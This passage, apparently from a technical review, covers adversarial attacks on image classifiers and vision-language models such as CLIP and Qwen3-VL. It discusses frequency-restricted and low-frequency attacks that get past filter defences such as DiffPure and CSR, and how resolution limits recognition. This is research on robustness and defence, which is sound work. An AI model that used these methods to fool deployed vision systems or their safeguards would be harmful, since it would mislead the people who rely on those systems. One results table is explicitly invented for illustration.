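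The same trade-off appears with natural changes to an image. In earlier work cited by Yin and colleagues, adversarial training helped against noise and many kinds of blur but cut accuracy on images with strongly altered contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%. Yin and colleagues attribute this difference to frequency, since contrast changes and fog mainly affect low frequencies, while noise and blur mainly affect high ones.

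However, two image changes with the same average frequency spectrum can affect a network quite differently, because the spectrum measures how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up to form edges and shapes. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

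A plausible cause of the high-frequency sensitivity is that fine detail helps with classification. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on images with the low frequencies removed, and the classifiers exceeded 50% accuracy using patterns that people can barely see. *High-frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) argues that such detail is part of the reason these networks do well on new images. An attacker who alters this detail is changing information that is useful for classification, as Jetley and colleagues also suspected.

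### Attacks restricted to low frequencies

Guo, Frank and Weinberger showed in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) that an attack can succeed while changing only the low frequencies of an image. This restriction can even help an attacker who sees only the model's outputs, not its gradients, because a trial-and-error search needs fewer queries when it covers only low frequencies.

This could simply mean that a smaller search space is easier to search. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested that explanation on 1,000 images of 299 × 299 pixels. They used the discrete cosine transform, which splits an image into cosine waves, and in each run let the attack change only the low-frequency waves, the middle ones, the high ones or a random selection. The narrowest low band covered 32 × 32 waves and the widest 256 × 256. The perturbation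 budget was 16/255 for attacks that aimed for any wrong label and 32/255 for those that aimed for a particular one.

In every setting, the low-frequency attack beat attacks restricted to other sets of frequencies, including a randomly chosen set, so its advantage did not come from the smaller search space. It beat an unrestricted attack on some targets but not others.

| Target and attacker | Better attack |
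|---|---|
| Ordinary network, attacker has its gradients | Unrestricted |
| Adversarially trained network, one step, any wrong label | Low-frequency |
| The same network, ten steps, any wrong label | About equal |
| The same network, ten steps, particular label | Low-frequency |
| The same network behind a filter unknown to the attacker | Low-frequency, by a wide margin |
| Ordinary network, perturbation made on other ordinary networks | No gain from low frequencies |

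The filters came from the four best defences in a 2017 competition: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of small geometric transformations, and median smoothing. The low-frequency attack succeeded as often against a network protected by the denoiser, the winning entry, as against the same network without it. The attacker had not optimised through any of these filters, so an attacker may need to know only that a defence removes fine detail, not how.

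These budgets are two and four times the usual 8/255, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that low-frequency perturbations are noticeable at 16/255. Their results also did not carry over to CIFAR-10. They attribute this to its 32-pixel images, which contain a narrower range of frequencies than larger photographs.

### How the spectrum depends on the dataset and the model

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset and do not, in general, lie at either end of the spectrum. They call it a misconception that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise, and report marked differences between models trained on CIFAR-10 and those trained on datasets derived from ImageNet. A defence tuned on one dataset may therefore remove the wrong frequencies on another.

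The frequencies of a perturbation also depend on the model. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) compares an ordinary network with one that relies more on low frequencies. For images from the same dataset, perturbations computed on the second network had more of their energy at low frequencies. An attacker with access to the gradients evidently perturbs whichever frequencies the model is sensitive to.

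Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured models' sensitivity to different frequencies by taking the Fourier transform of the input gradient. They found that models are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, training method and architecture. Adding a term to the training loss shifted this sensitivity and improved accuracy in robustness tests.

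These findings mean that a filtering test on a classifier cannot show how vulnerable it will be after an operator adds a low-pass filter and retrains the classifier on filtered images. The retrained classifier has to rely on the frequencies that remain, so perturbations computed on it will lie there too.

### Attacks on CLIP

Two studies from early 2026 seem to contradict each other. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* that attacks on CLIP depend on middle and high frequencies. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings and classifies an image by finding the label whose embedding is closest to the image's.

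The filtering test removed more and more of the high frequencies from 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far their embeddings moved. The embeddings changed gradually for clean photographs and for those with random noise of up to 4/255, but abruptly for attacked photographs, even when the perturbation budget was only 1/255.

In band-limited attacks, perturbations restricted to low frequencies, for example below 30 cycles, moved the embedding only slightly at small budgets. A low-frequency attack needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255, and at that strength it left visible waves in the picture.

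#### How much of the gradient is high-frequency

Nie and colleagues report that about 90% of the gradient's energy is at middle and high frequencies. Most waves are in that range anyway, so this figure doesn't by itself show that the energy is strongly concentrated there. If the low band ends at 40 cycles, the radius of their own filter, it contains the following share of the waves.

| Model | Image side (pixels) | Share of waves in the low band (%) | Share of gradient energy in the low band (%) |
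|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/32 | 224 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 224 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 224 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| CLIP-L/14@336 | 336 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

The two shares nearly match, even for the model with larger images. On this reading, the gradient is close to white noise, and attacks on CLIP are mostly high-frequency because most of the available waves are high-frequency.

However, the band-limited attacks suggest some real preference for high frequencies. If every wave has equal energy and the low band ends at 30 cycles, the earlier calculation predicts that a low-frequency attack needs about four times the budget of a high-frequency one. Nie and colleagues found a factor of eight. CLIP may be less sensitive to coarse changes than the gradient suggests, or the difference may arise because the network is nonlinear.

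They also offer a proof that low-frequency attacks are inefficient. It shows that a force pulling the image's embedding towards that of its blurred copy opposes the perturbation. But the proof assumes that the perturbation consists almost entirely of high frequencies, so it cannot explain why an attacker would choose them and does not apply to an attacker who avoids them.

#### A defence built on the filtering test

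Nie and colleagues turned the filtering test into a defence, Contrastive Spectral Rectification (CSR). It compares each image's embedding with that of a blurred copy. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85 (1 means they point in the same direction), CSR leaves the image alone. Otherwise it changes the image in three small gradient steps, moving its embedding towards that of the blurred copy and away from its original embedding. The changed image keeps its fine detail, so CSR should avoid much of the accuracy loss that blurring causes.

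The table gives average accuracy on 16 datasets, with attacks limited to 1/255.

| System | Clean images (%) | Attacked images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 63.6 | about 1 |
| With a low-pass filter | 56.7 | 34.5 |
| With CSR | 62.9 | 58.1 |

Under a stronger attack with a budget of 4/255, accuracy on sets of similar-looking classes, such as pet breeds and car models, was 8.2% with the low-pass filter and 60.3% with CSR. The blurred copy can therefore guide the correction of the image even when it is too damaged to classify reliably.

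On photographs of scenes, CSR was more accurate on images attacked at 4/255 (43.8%) than on clean ones (39.8%). Nie and colleagues suggest that the perturbation contains information about the decision boundary. This makes sense, because an attack that moves an image away from its correct label also reveals the direction back, and CSR moves the image in that direction. But this works only if the attacker ignores CSR. The paper tests varied attack objectives, but all of them target CLIP alone rather than CLIP and CSR together, so the accuracies are for an attacker unaware of CSR.

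### Attacks on Qwen3-VL

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found no such difference between the bands. They attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, on 400 multiple-choice questions with a budget of 8/255. At each step, they removed the perturbation's frequencies outside the chosen band.

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Answers that changed (%) |
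|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 81.25 | 95.25 |
| Low-frequency | 79.00 | 95.50 |
| High-frequency | 82.25 | 94.75 |

The success rates of the low-frequency and high-frequency attacks differ by 13 questions out of 400, which could easily be chance. Wani and colleagues conclude that the model is vulnerable across the whole spectrum.

The budgets can explain most of the apparent contradiction, because Nie and colleagues measured how much budget each band needs, while Wani and colleagues measured whether 8/255 is enough. If a low-frequency attack on CLIP needs eight times the budget of a high-frequency one, then a low-frequency attack at 8/255 is about as strong as a high-frequency attack at 1/255. An unrestricted attack at 1/255 already cut CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.9% to zero, so even a low-frequency attack should usually succeed on CLIP at 8/255, and success rates would differ little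 between the bands.

The models and tasks differ too. Qwen3-VL-2B chose from a short list of answers, so a small shift in its answer scores may have been enough to change its choice. CLIP chose among 1,000 classes on ImageNet, and part of the evidence on its frequency preference comes from shifts in its embeddings rather than changed labels.

The boundary between the bands also affects the comparison. Nie and colleagues give 0 to 30 cycles as an example of a low band. In one of the tests by Sharma and colleagues, the low band contains 128 × 128 waves, which reach about 64 cycles along each side of a somewhat larger image. Much of that band would be middle-frequency by Nie and colleagues' example, which may partly explain why low frequencies looked so effective in 2019. Wani and colleagues separate the bands with a circular mask, and a wider circle makes the low-frequency attack easier.

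The Qwen3-VL figures should also be treated with caution. When Wani and colleagues added random noise instead of an attack, about half of the answers changed, whichever frequency band the noise was in. In a separate test on 100 images from another dataset, random noise changed only 2.9% of the answers. The two tests are not directly comparable, but with such a large gap, something other than the noise may have made the answers unstable in the frequency experiment. If so, many of the 95% of answers that changed under attack might have changed without it.

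### What adversarial training does to the spectrum

Yin and colleagues report that attacks on an ordinary network have more high-frequency energy and that adversarial training shifts the energy towards low frequencies. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, likewise say that adversarial training typically makes a network less sensitive to high frequencies and more dependent on low ones. This would be expected if training on attacked images teaches the network to ignore the fine patterns that attacks exploit, so that the attacker has to use coarser ones.

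Sharma and colleagues found that their adversarially trained ImageNet networks were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended ones. Much of their apparent robustness came from testing with perturbations that used high frequencies. The leading adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 did not have this weakness.

#### Whether reliance on low frequencies makes a network robust

Robust networks tend to rely on low frequencies, so steering a network towards low frequencies might make it more robust. In 2022, Li and colleagues linked robustness to reliance on low frequencies in a study of networks trained to resemble brain activity. They found that blurring a network's input could also make it more robust.

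Diffusion models provide one test of the idea. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model. Attacks on this classifier made about as little use of high frequencies as attacks on an adversarially trained network. The two still differed greatly in robustness. The diffusion-based classifier was more robust than an ordinary network to small perturbations, but it needed adversarial training to be competitive against larger ones.

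Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the causal claim more directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They used networks trained to make their internal responses more like brain scans of people viewing the same images. Each network was trained to match one of seven visual areas, and matching later areas made a network more robust. They attacked these networks and four controls with a budget of 4/255 and measured how much of each perturbation's energy fell in each octave.

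The perturbation spectra of the more robust networks differed as follows. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the networks by robustness gives the same order as ranking them by the share of their perturbations' energy in the band.

| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation between robustness and share of perturbation energy |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

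The strongest correlation was in the middle of the spectrum, in a band that earlier research had identified as critical for human object recognition. The relation changes direction more than once, so "robust networks use low frequencies" is too simple a description.

Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely more on particular frequency bands. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions that kept their structure in only one band. In the other bands, they kept the strength of each wave but shifted its position at random, which destroys shapes. They then attacked the new networks and confirmed that this reliance had shifted as intended.

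Steering networks towards the 28–56 band made them less robust, despite the correlation of 0.98, and stronger steering reduced their robustness further. Steering them towards low frequencies helped a little at best, although it changed their frequency preferences much more than imitating the brain did. Steering them towards both bands also left them less robust than ordinary networks. Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency profile is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations, and only a small part of the reason the brain-imitating networks are robust.

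The experiment leaves open the possibility that low frequencies matter. Scrambling only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles in training images reduced the networks' robustness more than scrambling the 28–56 band did. Networks seem to need coarse information to be robust, but preferring it is not enough, because they can still learn coarse patterns that an attacker can change within the budget.

### When adversarial perturbations are high-frequency

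The description fits an attacker who has the gradients of an ordinary full-size network, a small perturbation budget and no filter to get past. Such an attacker does best by using every wave the network responds to, and most waves are fine. A low-pass filter then removes most of the perturbation's energy and little of the photograph's, as the octave argument predicts. The filtering test on CLIP fits this case well.

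An attacker who expects a filter, a resize or an unfamiliar network has a reason to avoid fine detail in the perturbation. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, show that coarser perturbations can be effective in that situation. Their attack uses the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which compresses a picture into a small code and reconstructs the picture from it. The attack changes the code instead of the pixels, so the changes in the reconstructed picture are mostly smooth. It also uses EOT over random resizes and crops.

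In spectra measured on 100 images, the new attack's perturbations had their energy much more concentrated at low frequencies than those of competing attacks. Perturbations made on ResNet-50 fooled nine networks, including ResNet-50 itself, 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for the best competitor. Against DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model, the new attack succeeded 63.9% of the time and the best competitor 35.5%.

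These perturbations were large. The nominal budget was 16/255, or 16 levels per value, but the attack only penalised changes beyond it, and the reported image quality implies a typical change of about 20 levels. Part of this comes from the autoencoder, which changes a typical value by about 13 levels even without an attack. In a small study with eight participants, people took 19.0% of the attacked images for originals, compared with 91.5% of the clean ones. The attack also differs from others in more than its spectrum, so its success does not isolate the contribution of low frequencies.

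An attacker can also ignore the usual perturbation budget and change colours across the whole picture. Nie and colleagues tested this on CLIP with an attack that adjusts an image's colour curves, as photo-editing software does. CSR's accuracy was only 3.7% under this attack, because blurring the image left the misleading colours in place. Its accuracy was 57.3% against an attack confined to a 32 × 32 pixel square in one corner.

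An attacker who knows that fine detail will disappear has to use the remaining frequencies, which require a larger perturbation. When Nie and colleagues compared a low band with a high one on CLIP, the low band required a perturbation about eight times as large. That difference could determine whether an attack succeeds at a limit of 1/255, where the attacker has little to spare. It probably does not at the standard limit of 8/255, since a high-frequency attack on an undefended CLIP model needs only a fraction of that.

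## Which images lose their class when resolution falls

Filtering out fine detail is useful as a defence only if an observer can still recognise the object afterwards. That depends on the picture, the observer, and the number of classes the observer must choose between. A trolleybus that fills the frame remains recognisable at a small fraction of its original resolution, but two bird species that differ only in a stripe above the eye may look the same once the stripe is much narrower than a pixel.

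### What people recognise in very small images

Torralba, Fergus and Freeman (2007), in *Tiny images*, found that people recognise scenes about as well in colour images of 32 × 32 pixels as in photographs of several megapixels. Torralba (2009), in *How many pixels make an image?*, found that viewers of 32 × 32 images could also name four or five objects per scene with 80% accuracy, even though some of those objects were unrecognisable when shown alone.

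The setting makes up for the missing detail. The xcorr blog post *how many pixels make an object like 30* (2011) describes one of Torralba's examples, in which a viewer correctly labelled a sink of about 8 × 4 pixels. The sink was in a bathroom, where one expects it. Viewers might well have called a white toaster in the same place a sink too. Tests on ordinary photographs therefore overstate how much people can see of the object itself.

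Low-resolution images are also easier to classify when the list of possible answers is short. *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks with applications to image resolution* (2022) describes a CIFAR-10 picture that is not immediately recognisable as a cat, but "cat" is the obvious choice when the alternatives include a ship, a truck and a frog. ImageNet has several classes of domestic cat, so the same picture would have no obvious label there. Searston, Thompson and colleagues (2019) found in *How low can you go?* that people could tell categories of images apart well above chance at 2 × 2 pixels. Four pixels record only the average shade of each quarter of the picture, which may be enough to choose between two categories but is hardly enough to name an object without a list.

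### Minimal recognisable images

A single small crop or drop in resolution can make a picture unrecognisable to most people. In 2016, Ullman, Assif, Fetaya and Harari repeatedly cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until more than half of their viewers failed to name the object. They then calculated a "recognition gap", which *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes as the share of people who recognised the smallest recognisable version minus the share who recognised the next one down. The gap averaged 0.71, or 71 percentage points, for people and 0.14 for the computer models of the time, tested on the same images.

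Ullman and colleagues chose images at the limit of human recognition and concluded that people rely on features the models did not use. But a model would show no drop at that point if it had stopped recognising the object several steps earlier or could still recognise it several steps later. In a follow-up study, researchers used a machine to search for fragile images, and the pattern reversed: the drop was moderately large for a neural network and small for people. Together, the studies suggest that people and networks stop recognising the same picture at different points, but they don't settle how the drops compare because they also selected images differently in other ways.

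A filter with a fixed output size will reduce some images below the resolution needed to recognise them and leave others well above it. The average loss of accuracy can therefore be small even when a minority of images have become unrecognisable.

### ImageNet at 16, 32 and 64 pixels

In *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) shrank every ImageNet image by area averaging and trained new networks on the small versions. The best network at each size performed as follows on new images.

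| Side (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | First answer correct (%) | Correct class among first five answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.9 | 40.1 | 64.9 |
| 32 | 37.1 | 59.0 | 81.1 |
| 64 | 37.6 | 67.7 | 87.4 |

The 32-pixel network did about as well as AlexNet had on full-size images, which have roughly 50 times as many pixels. With networks of about equal size, reducing images from 64 to 32 pixels lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, and reducing them from 32 to 16 lowered it by 14.6. Network size mattered even more. At 32 pixels, accuracy rose from 32.0% with 0.44 million parameters to 59.0% with 37.1 million. So when a small network misclassifies a small image, the pixels may still contain enough information to identify the class.

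Accuracy varies widely between classes. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ranked all 1,000 classes by how often a medium-sized network's top five guesses included the right answer at 32 pixels. Trolleybuses came first with 100%. The sloth bear ranked 250th with 88%, the bulbul (a songbird) 500th with 80%, and the projectile 750th with 70%. Plastic bags came last with 26%, or 13 of the 50 test pictures.

A trolleybus has a fixed, boxy outline and usually stands in a street. A plastic bag can be any shape or colour, and it often shows whatever is inside or behind it. However, plastic bags are probably hard to classify at any size. The ranking covers how well a network recognises each class at 32 pixels and has no full-size figures for comparison, so it doesn't directly measure which classes lose most from shrinking.

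### Current models at low resolution

Pathak, Marjit and colleagues made the broadest recent measurements in *LR0.FM* (2025), testing 66 versions of CLIP and related models on 15 datasets. They shrank each image with bicubic interpolation and enlarged it again to the model's input size, as many filter defences do. The models had no extra training for small images. The table shows the share of full-size accuracy that each of three models kept, averaged over the datasets.

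| Side after shrinking (pixels) | EVA-CLIP B/16 (%) | CLIP ViT-L/14 (%) | CLIP ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 98.4 | 97.1 | 92.5 |
| 64 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 70.2 |
| 32 | 74.4 | 63.4 | 32.8 |
| 16 | 38.0 | 25.7 | 10.0 |

EVA-CLIP's accuracy fell from 69.6% at full size to 65.2% at 64 pixels, 53.5% at 32 and 28.1% at 16. Reducing images to 64 pixels (k = 3.5) therefore lowers this model's accuracy fairly little, but it lowers the accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 by nearly a third. Larger models generally lost less accuracy at low resolution, so a filter size that suits one model may make another far less accurate.

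Models also held up differently across datasets. They did best on sets such as Caltech101, which has 101 broad object categories, less well on ImageNet, and worst on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that a standard network had misclassified at full size. This suggests that images already hard to classify when sharp tolerate less loss of resolution.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, noisy pictures and blurred ones. The people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 broad classes, such as dog, chair and airplane. The best of the networks matched or beat people on most of the sets, and training on more images helped more than any change of architecture.

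Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, shrank these pictures to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged them again. The accuracy of a large OpenCLIP model, an open-source version of CLIP, fell only from 78% to 75%, while people, who saw the unfiltered versions, averaged 72%. The model's mistakes also became more like people's, with agreement rising from 0.28 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This test favours filtering because, with only 16 classes, the model rarely has to tell similar things apart.

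### Written text

Text is the clearest case of information that lies almost entirely in fine detail. In *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) shrank the images in several benchmarks before giving them to Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. GQA and MMBench contain general questions, POPE contains questions about whether a certain object is present, OCRBench tests reading, and ChartQA covers charts.

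| Question set | Full size | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 62.3 | 59.2 | 55.5 | 52.6 | 43.5 |
| MMBench | 78.9 | 75.0 | 69.0 | 66.4 | 51.6 |
| POPE | 88.4 | 86.2 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 72.8 |
| OCRBench | 80.7 | 64.9 | 48.8 | 40.3 | 13.2 |
| ChartQA | 81.6 | 65.0 | 24.8 | 12.7 | 12.1 |

At a downscaling factor of k = 3, the model's score fell by 57 points on ChartQA and by less than 6 on POPE. Letters become illegible fairly abruptly below a certain size. A capital E needs at least five rows of pixels, for its three bars and the two gaps between them. A letter 12 pixels tall has six rows left at k = 2 but only four at k = 3, which may be why the chart score fell so steeply between them. After k = 4 the chart score hardly changed, presumably because the model could read almost nothing and its remaining correct answers came from guessing or from the layout.

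Guessing also raises scores on the general question sets. POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model given no image would still score about 50. The fall from 88.4 to 72.8 at k = 10 therefore removes about 40% of the points the model gained from having the image.

Many questions nevertheless need little resolution. In *VisionThink*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model that first receives a copy of the image with a quarter of the pixels (k = 2) and can request the original. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, it scored 68.5, compared with 68.6 for a version trained and tested only on full-size images. On MathVista, where many pictures contain text and diagrams, it scored 67.5, compared with 71.2. The model could have requested the original every time, so it evidently didn't always do so when it needed the missing detail.

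### Similar species, textures and small objects

Images of fine-grained classes, such as animal breeds and car models, lose the details that distinguish one class from another before they lose the general shape. Pathak and colleagues report EVA-CLIP's results on the Oxford Pets dataset, which contains 37 breeds of cat and dog. The model classified 82.5% of photographs correctly at 32 pixels and 51.8% at 16 pixels. At 16 pixels, the right breed was among its top five predictions for 84.7% of photographs, so for about a third of them the model narrowed down the breed but ranked a wrong one first.

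The confusions in other datasets fit this description. EVA-CLIP mixed up vultures with bald eagles, and bubbles with balloons. Stranger errors appeared at very low resolution, such as confusing a church with a volcano, though the two have similar outlines.

Generative enlargement does not restore the missing markings. When Pathak and colleagues used the diffusion model Inf-DiT to add plausible detail to the pet images, EVA-CLIP's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 73.4% at 32 pixels and from 51.8% to 29.0% at 16 pixels. The added fur may look realistic without matching the animal's breed.

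Texture is vulnerable for the same reason. Fergus and Torralba note in *Object recognition in small images* that pictures of 32 × 32 pixels lack the texture cues many recognition programs relied on, so programs have to use context more. Wolff and colleagues measured the effect with pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, OpenCLIP chose the shape 60% of the time at full resolution and 91% after reduction to 64 pixels. People chose the shape 96% of the time.

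For most objects this change is harmless or even useful, because shape usually gives the right answer, but it does harm where the shapes are the same and only the surface differs, as with two kinds of woven cloth. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* suggests that networks adapt to the features available in each class. For classes with little texture, they learned coarser features from the arrangement of finer ones. Even so, the features needed to recognise objects in one such dataset covered at most 4 to 5% of the image. In an image 224 pixels a side, that is a patch of about 47 × 47 pixels. Downscaling by k = 4 shrinks the patch to about 12 × 12 pixels, which can still hold an outline but not much of a surface pattern.

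Small objects can become unrecognisable even when their shape is simple, because the filter's output size applies to the whole picture. An object that takes up a tenth of the width of a 224-pixel photograph is about 22 pixels wide. At k = 4, the photograph still has 56 pixels a side, which would be plenty if the object filled the frame, but the object's width falls to fewer than 6 pixels, about as many as in Torralba's sink. An observer can only infer such an object from its surroundings, and probably won't recognise it in an unusual place.

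Some indirect evidence comes from *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), a collection of images that a CLIP model mislabelled. Classifiers with larger inputs tended to do better on it, and the best, which takes 800×800-pixel images, reached 39.0% accuracy. These classifiers also differ in other ways, so resolution may be only part of the reason.

### Lost information or an unfamiliar size

A classifier can fail on a small image because the class is no longer visible, or because it wasn't trained on images of that size. Retraining helps to distinguish these causes. If a new network trained on small images classifies them correctly, the images still contain enough information to identify the class.

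In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019), Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at different image sizes and tested each copy at several sizes. The figures are the percentages of images for which the model's top prediction was correct.

| Test size (pixels) | Trained at 64 | Trained at 128 | Trained at 224 | Trained at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.2 | 48.3 | 29.4 | 12.6 |
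| 128 | 68.2 | 73.3 | 65.4 | 48.0 |
| 224 | 55.3 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| 384 | 23.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 78.2 |

The network trained at 224 pixels scored 77.0% at that size and 29.4% at 64, a loss of 47.6 points. One can split this loss using the network trained at 64:

recovered by retraining: 63.2 − 29.4 = 33.8 points

not recovered: 77.0 − 63.2 = 13.8 points

About 71% of the loss therefore came from the mismatch between training and test sizes. At 128 pixels the total loss was 11.6 points, and retraining recovered 7.9 of them. The unrecovered part may not be lost information, because a better network might recover more. The largest 64-pixel network of Chrabaszcz and colleagues reached 67.7% accuracy, though a larger network would probably also do better at full size.

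The network trained at 64 pixels also shows that a mismatch between training and test resolution reduces accuracy. Its accuracy fell from 63.2% at 64 pixels to 55.3% at 224 and 23.8% at 384. The larger images contained more detail, so missing information cannot explain the decline.

Touvron and colleagues fed the 64-pixel images, without enlarging them, to a network trained at 224 pixels. Objects looked much smaller than in training, and the network's last feature map shrank from 7 × 7 positions to 2 × 2. Adjusting only the last layers to the new size raised accuracy from 29.4% to 41.7%.

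Enlarging the small image before classification keeps objects at their usual size and avoids much of this mismatch. CLIP's ResNet-50 kept 70% of its accuracy in the 64-pixel test with enlargement, while Touvron's network kept 38% without it. The networks differed in training and test sets, so enlargement may not explain the whole difference. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Llama-3.2, which resizes every image to a fixed size, declined more gradually at low resolution than a model whose score dropped to 8.68% at 64 × 64 pixels.

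If a model was trained mostly on sharp pictures, a blurred one differs from most of its training data even after enlargement. Pathak and colleagues tested how much extra training could help. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained a small set of added values so that its output for a shrunken picture resembled its output for the sharp original. The training pictures were synthetic and came from none of the 15 test datasets. The average accuracy of one model, MetaCLIP, rose from 23.4% to 30.2% at 16 pixels and from 47.0% to 51.0% at 32. At 64 pixels it fell slightly, from 62.9% to 62.6%, even though accuracy before the extra training was 6.5 points lower than at full size. More of the loss may come from missing information at 64 pixels than at the smaller sizes, or this rather light method may be unable to repair it.

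Retraining has to match the filter. Geirhos, Medina Temme and Rauber (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that networks trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that kind but did very badly on others. A network retrained on averaged images may thus still fail on images filtered in another way. It also follows that when a filter is put in front of an unchanged network, accuracy on clean images drops both because the filter removes detail and because the network was not trained on filtered images, as with the nearly 10 points AlexNet lost in the experiment by Jetley and colleagues. An operator who can retrain the network should expect a smaller drop.

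### Finding an image's lowest recognisable resolution

The lowest recognisable resolution is the smallest size at which a given observer still names the class correctly. It belongs to the picture, the observer and the list of answers together. One can measure it as follows:

1. Choose the observer and the list of permitted answers, and decide how to shrink the image and whether to enlarge it again. Area averaging is a sensible choice because it limits aliasing.
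2. Make a series of copies from full size down to about 8 pixels a side, each roughly 30% smaller than the one before.
3. Collect several answers at every size. For a classifier, shift the picture by a few pixels before shrinking it. For people, recruit many viewers and show each of them only one size, because anyone who has seen the sharp version will recognise the blurred one.
4. Start at full size and go down until the share of correct answers first drops below a fixed threshold, such as the 50% that Ullman and colleagues used. The last size before the drop is the lowest recognisable resolution.
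5. Repeat the test with a network trained on small images. If it succeeds where the original classifier failed, the original failed because of the unfamiliar size.

Accuracy often doesn't fall steadily as images shrink, so testing a middle size and then searching only the upper or lower half saves time but can be unreliable. Touvron and colleagues changed the test size one pixel at a time and found that accuracy jumped up and down, with drops at multiples of 32, where the network's feature map changes size. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures such instability separately, using 14,400 samples at 12 resolutions.

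A single correct answer is weak evidence that a low-resolution image retains enough detail, because the observer may have guessed. Yang and colleagues rewarded their model for correct answers and slightly penalised it for requesting the full-size image. Lucky guesses on low-resolution images earned enough reward that the model stopped requesting the full-size ones. To collect better training examples, they tested the model on each question eight times at each resolution. They counted low resolution as sufficient only if all 16 answers were correct, and high resolution as necessary only if it produced at least six more correct answers than low resolution.

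For a whole dataset, the threshold should also account for chance. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a model that classified 2.7% of aircraft correctly at full size and 1.0% at 16 pixels. With 100 classes, guessing would also achieve 1.0%, so the model did no better than chance at 16 pixels, although it kept 37% of its full-size accuracy.

### When a changed label looks like an attack

Shrinking an image often undoes a perturbation, so an operator might flag as suspicious any image whose label changes after shrinking. This works only for images that are still recognisable at the smaller size. The following invented results illustrate this with two unattacked photographs, one of a trolleybus and one of a vulture, and eight answers from one classifier at each size.

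| Side (pixels) | Trolleybus, correct answers | Most frequent label | Vulture, correct answers | Most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 8 | trolleybus | 8 | vulture |
| 112 | 8 | trolleybus | 7 | vulture |
| 56 | 8 | trolleybus | 2 | bald eagle |
| 28 | 6 | trolleybus | 0 | bald eagle |
| 14 | 1 | freight car | 0 | kite |

With a threshold of 50%, the lowest recognisable resolution is 28 pixels for the trolleybus and 112 for the vulture. If the operator compares the labels at 224 and 56 pixels, the unaltered trolleybus passes. If an attacker makes the classifier label it a snowplough at 224 pixels, shrinking the image may well restore "trolleybus", and the mismatch then raises a justified alarm.

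The vulture image triggers the same alarm even though nobody has attacked it. At 56 pixels, the bird's head is a few blurred dots, and "bald eagle" is a reasonable label for what remains. An operator who trusts the filtered label would conclude that someone had altered an image of an eagle to make it classify as a vulture, and would replace the correct label with a wrong one.

Such false alarms can outnumber the real ones when attacks are rare. In the 2019 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, shrinking pictures to 85% changed 4.4% of clean labels and corrected 88% of attacked ones. If one picture in 1,000 is an attack, a million pictures would produce about 44,000 false alarms and 880 real ones, so only about one alarm in 50 would be real. Shrinking the pictures further would change the labels of more clean ones.

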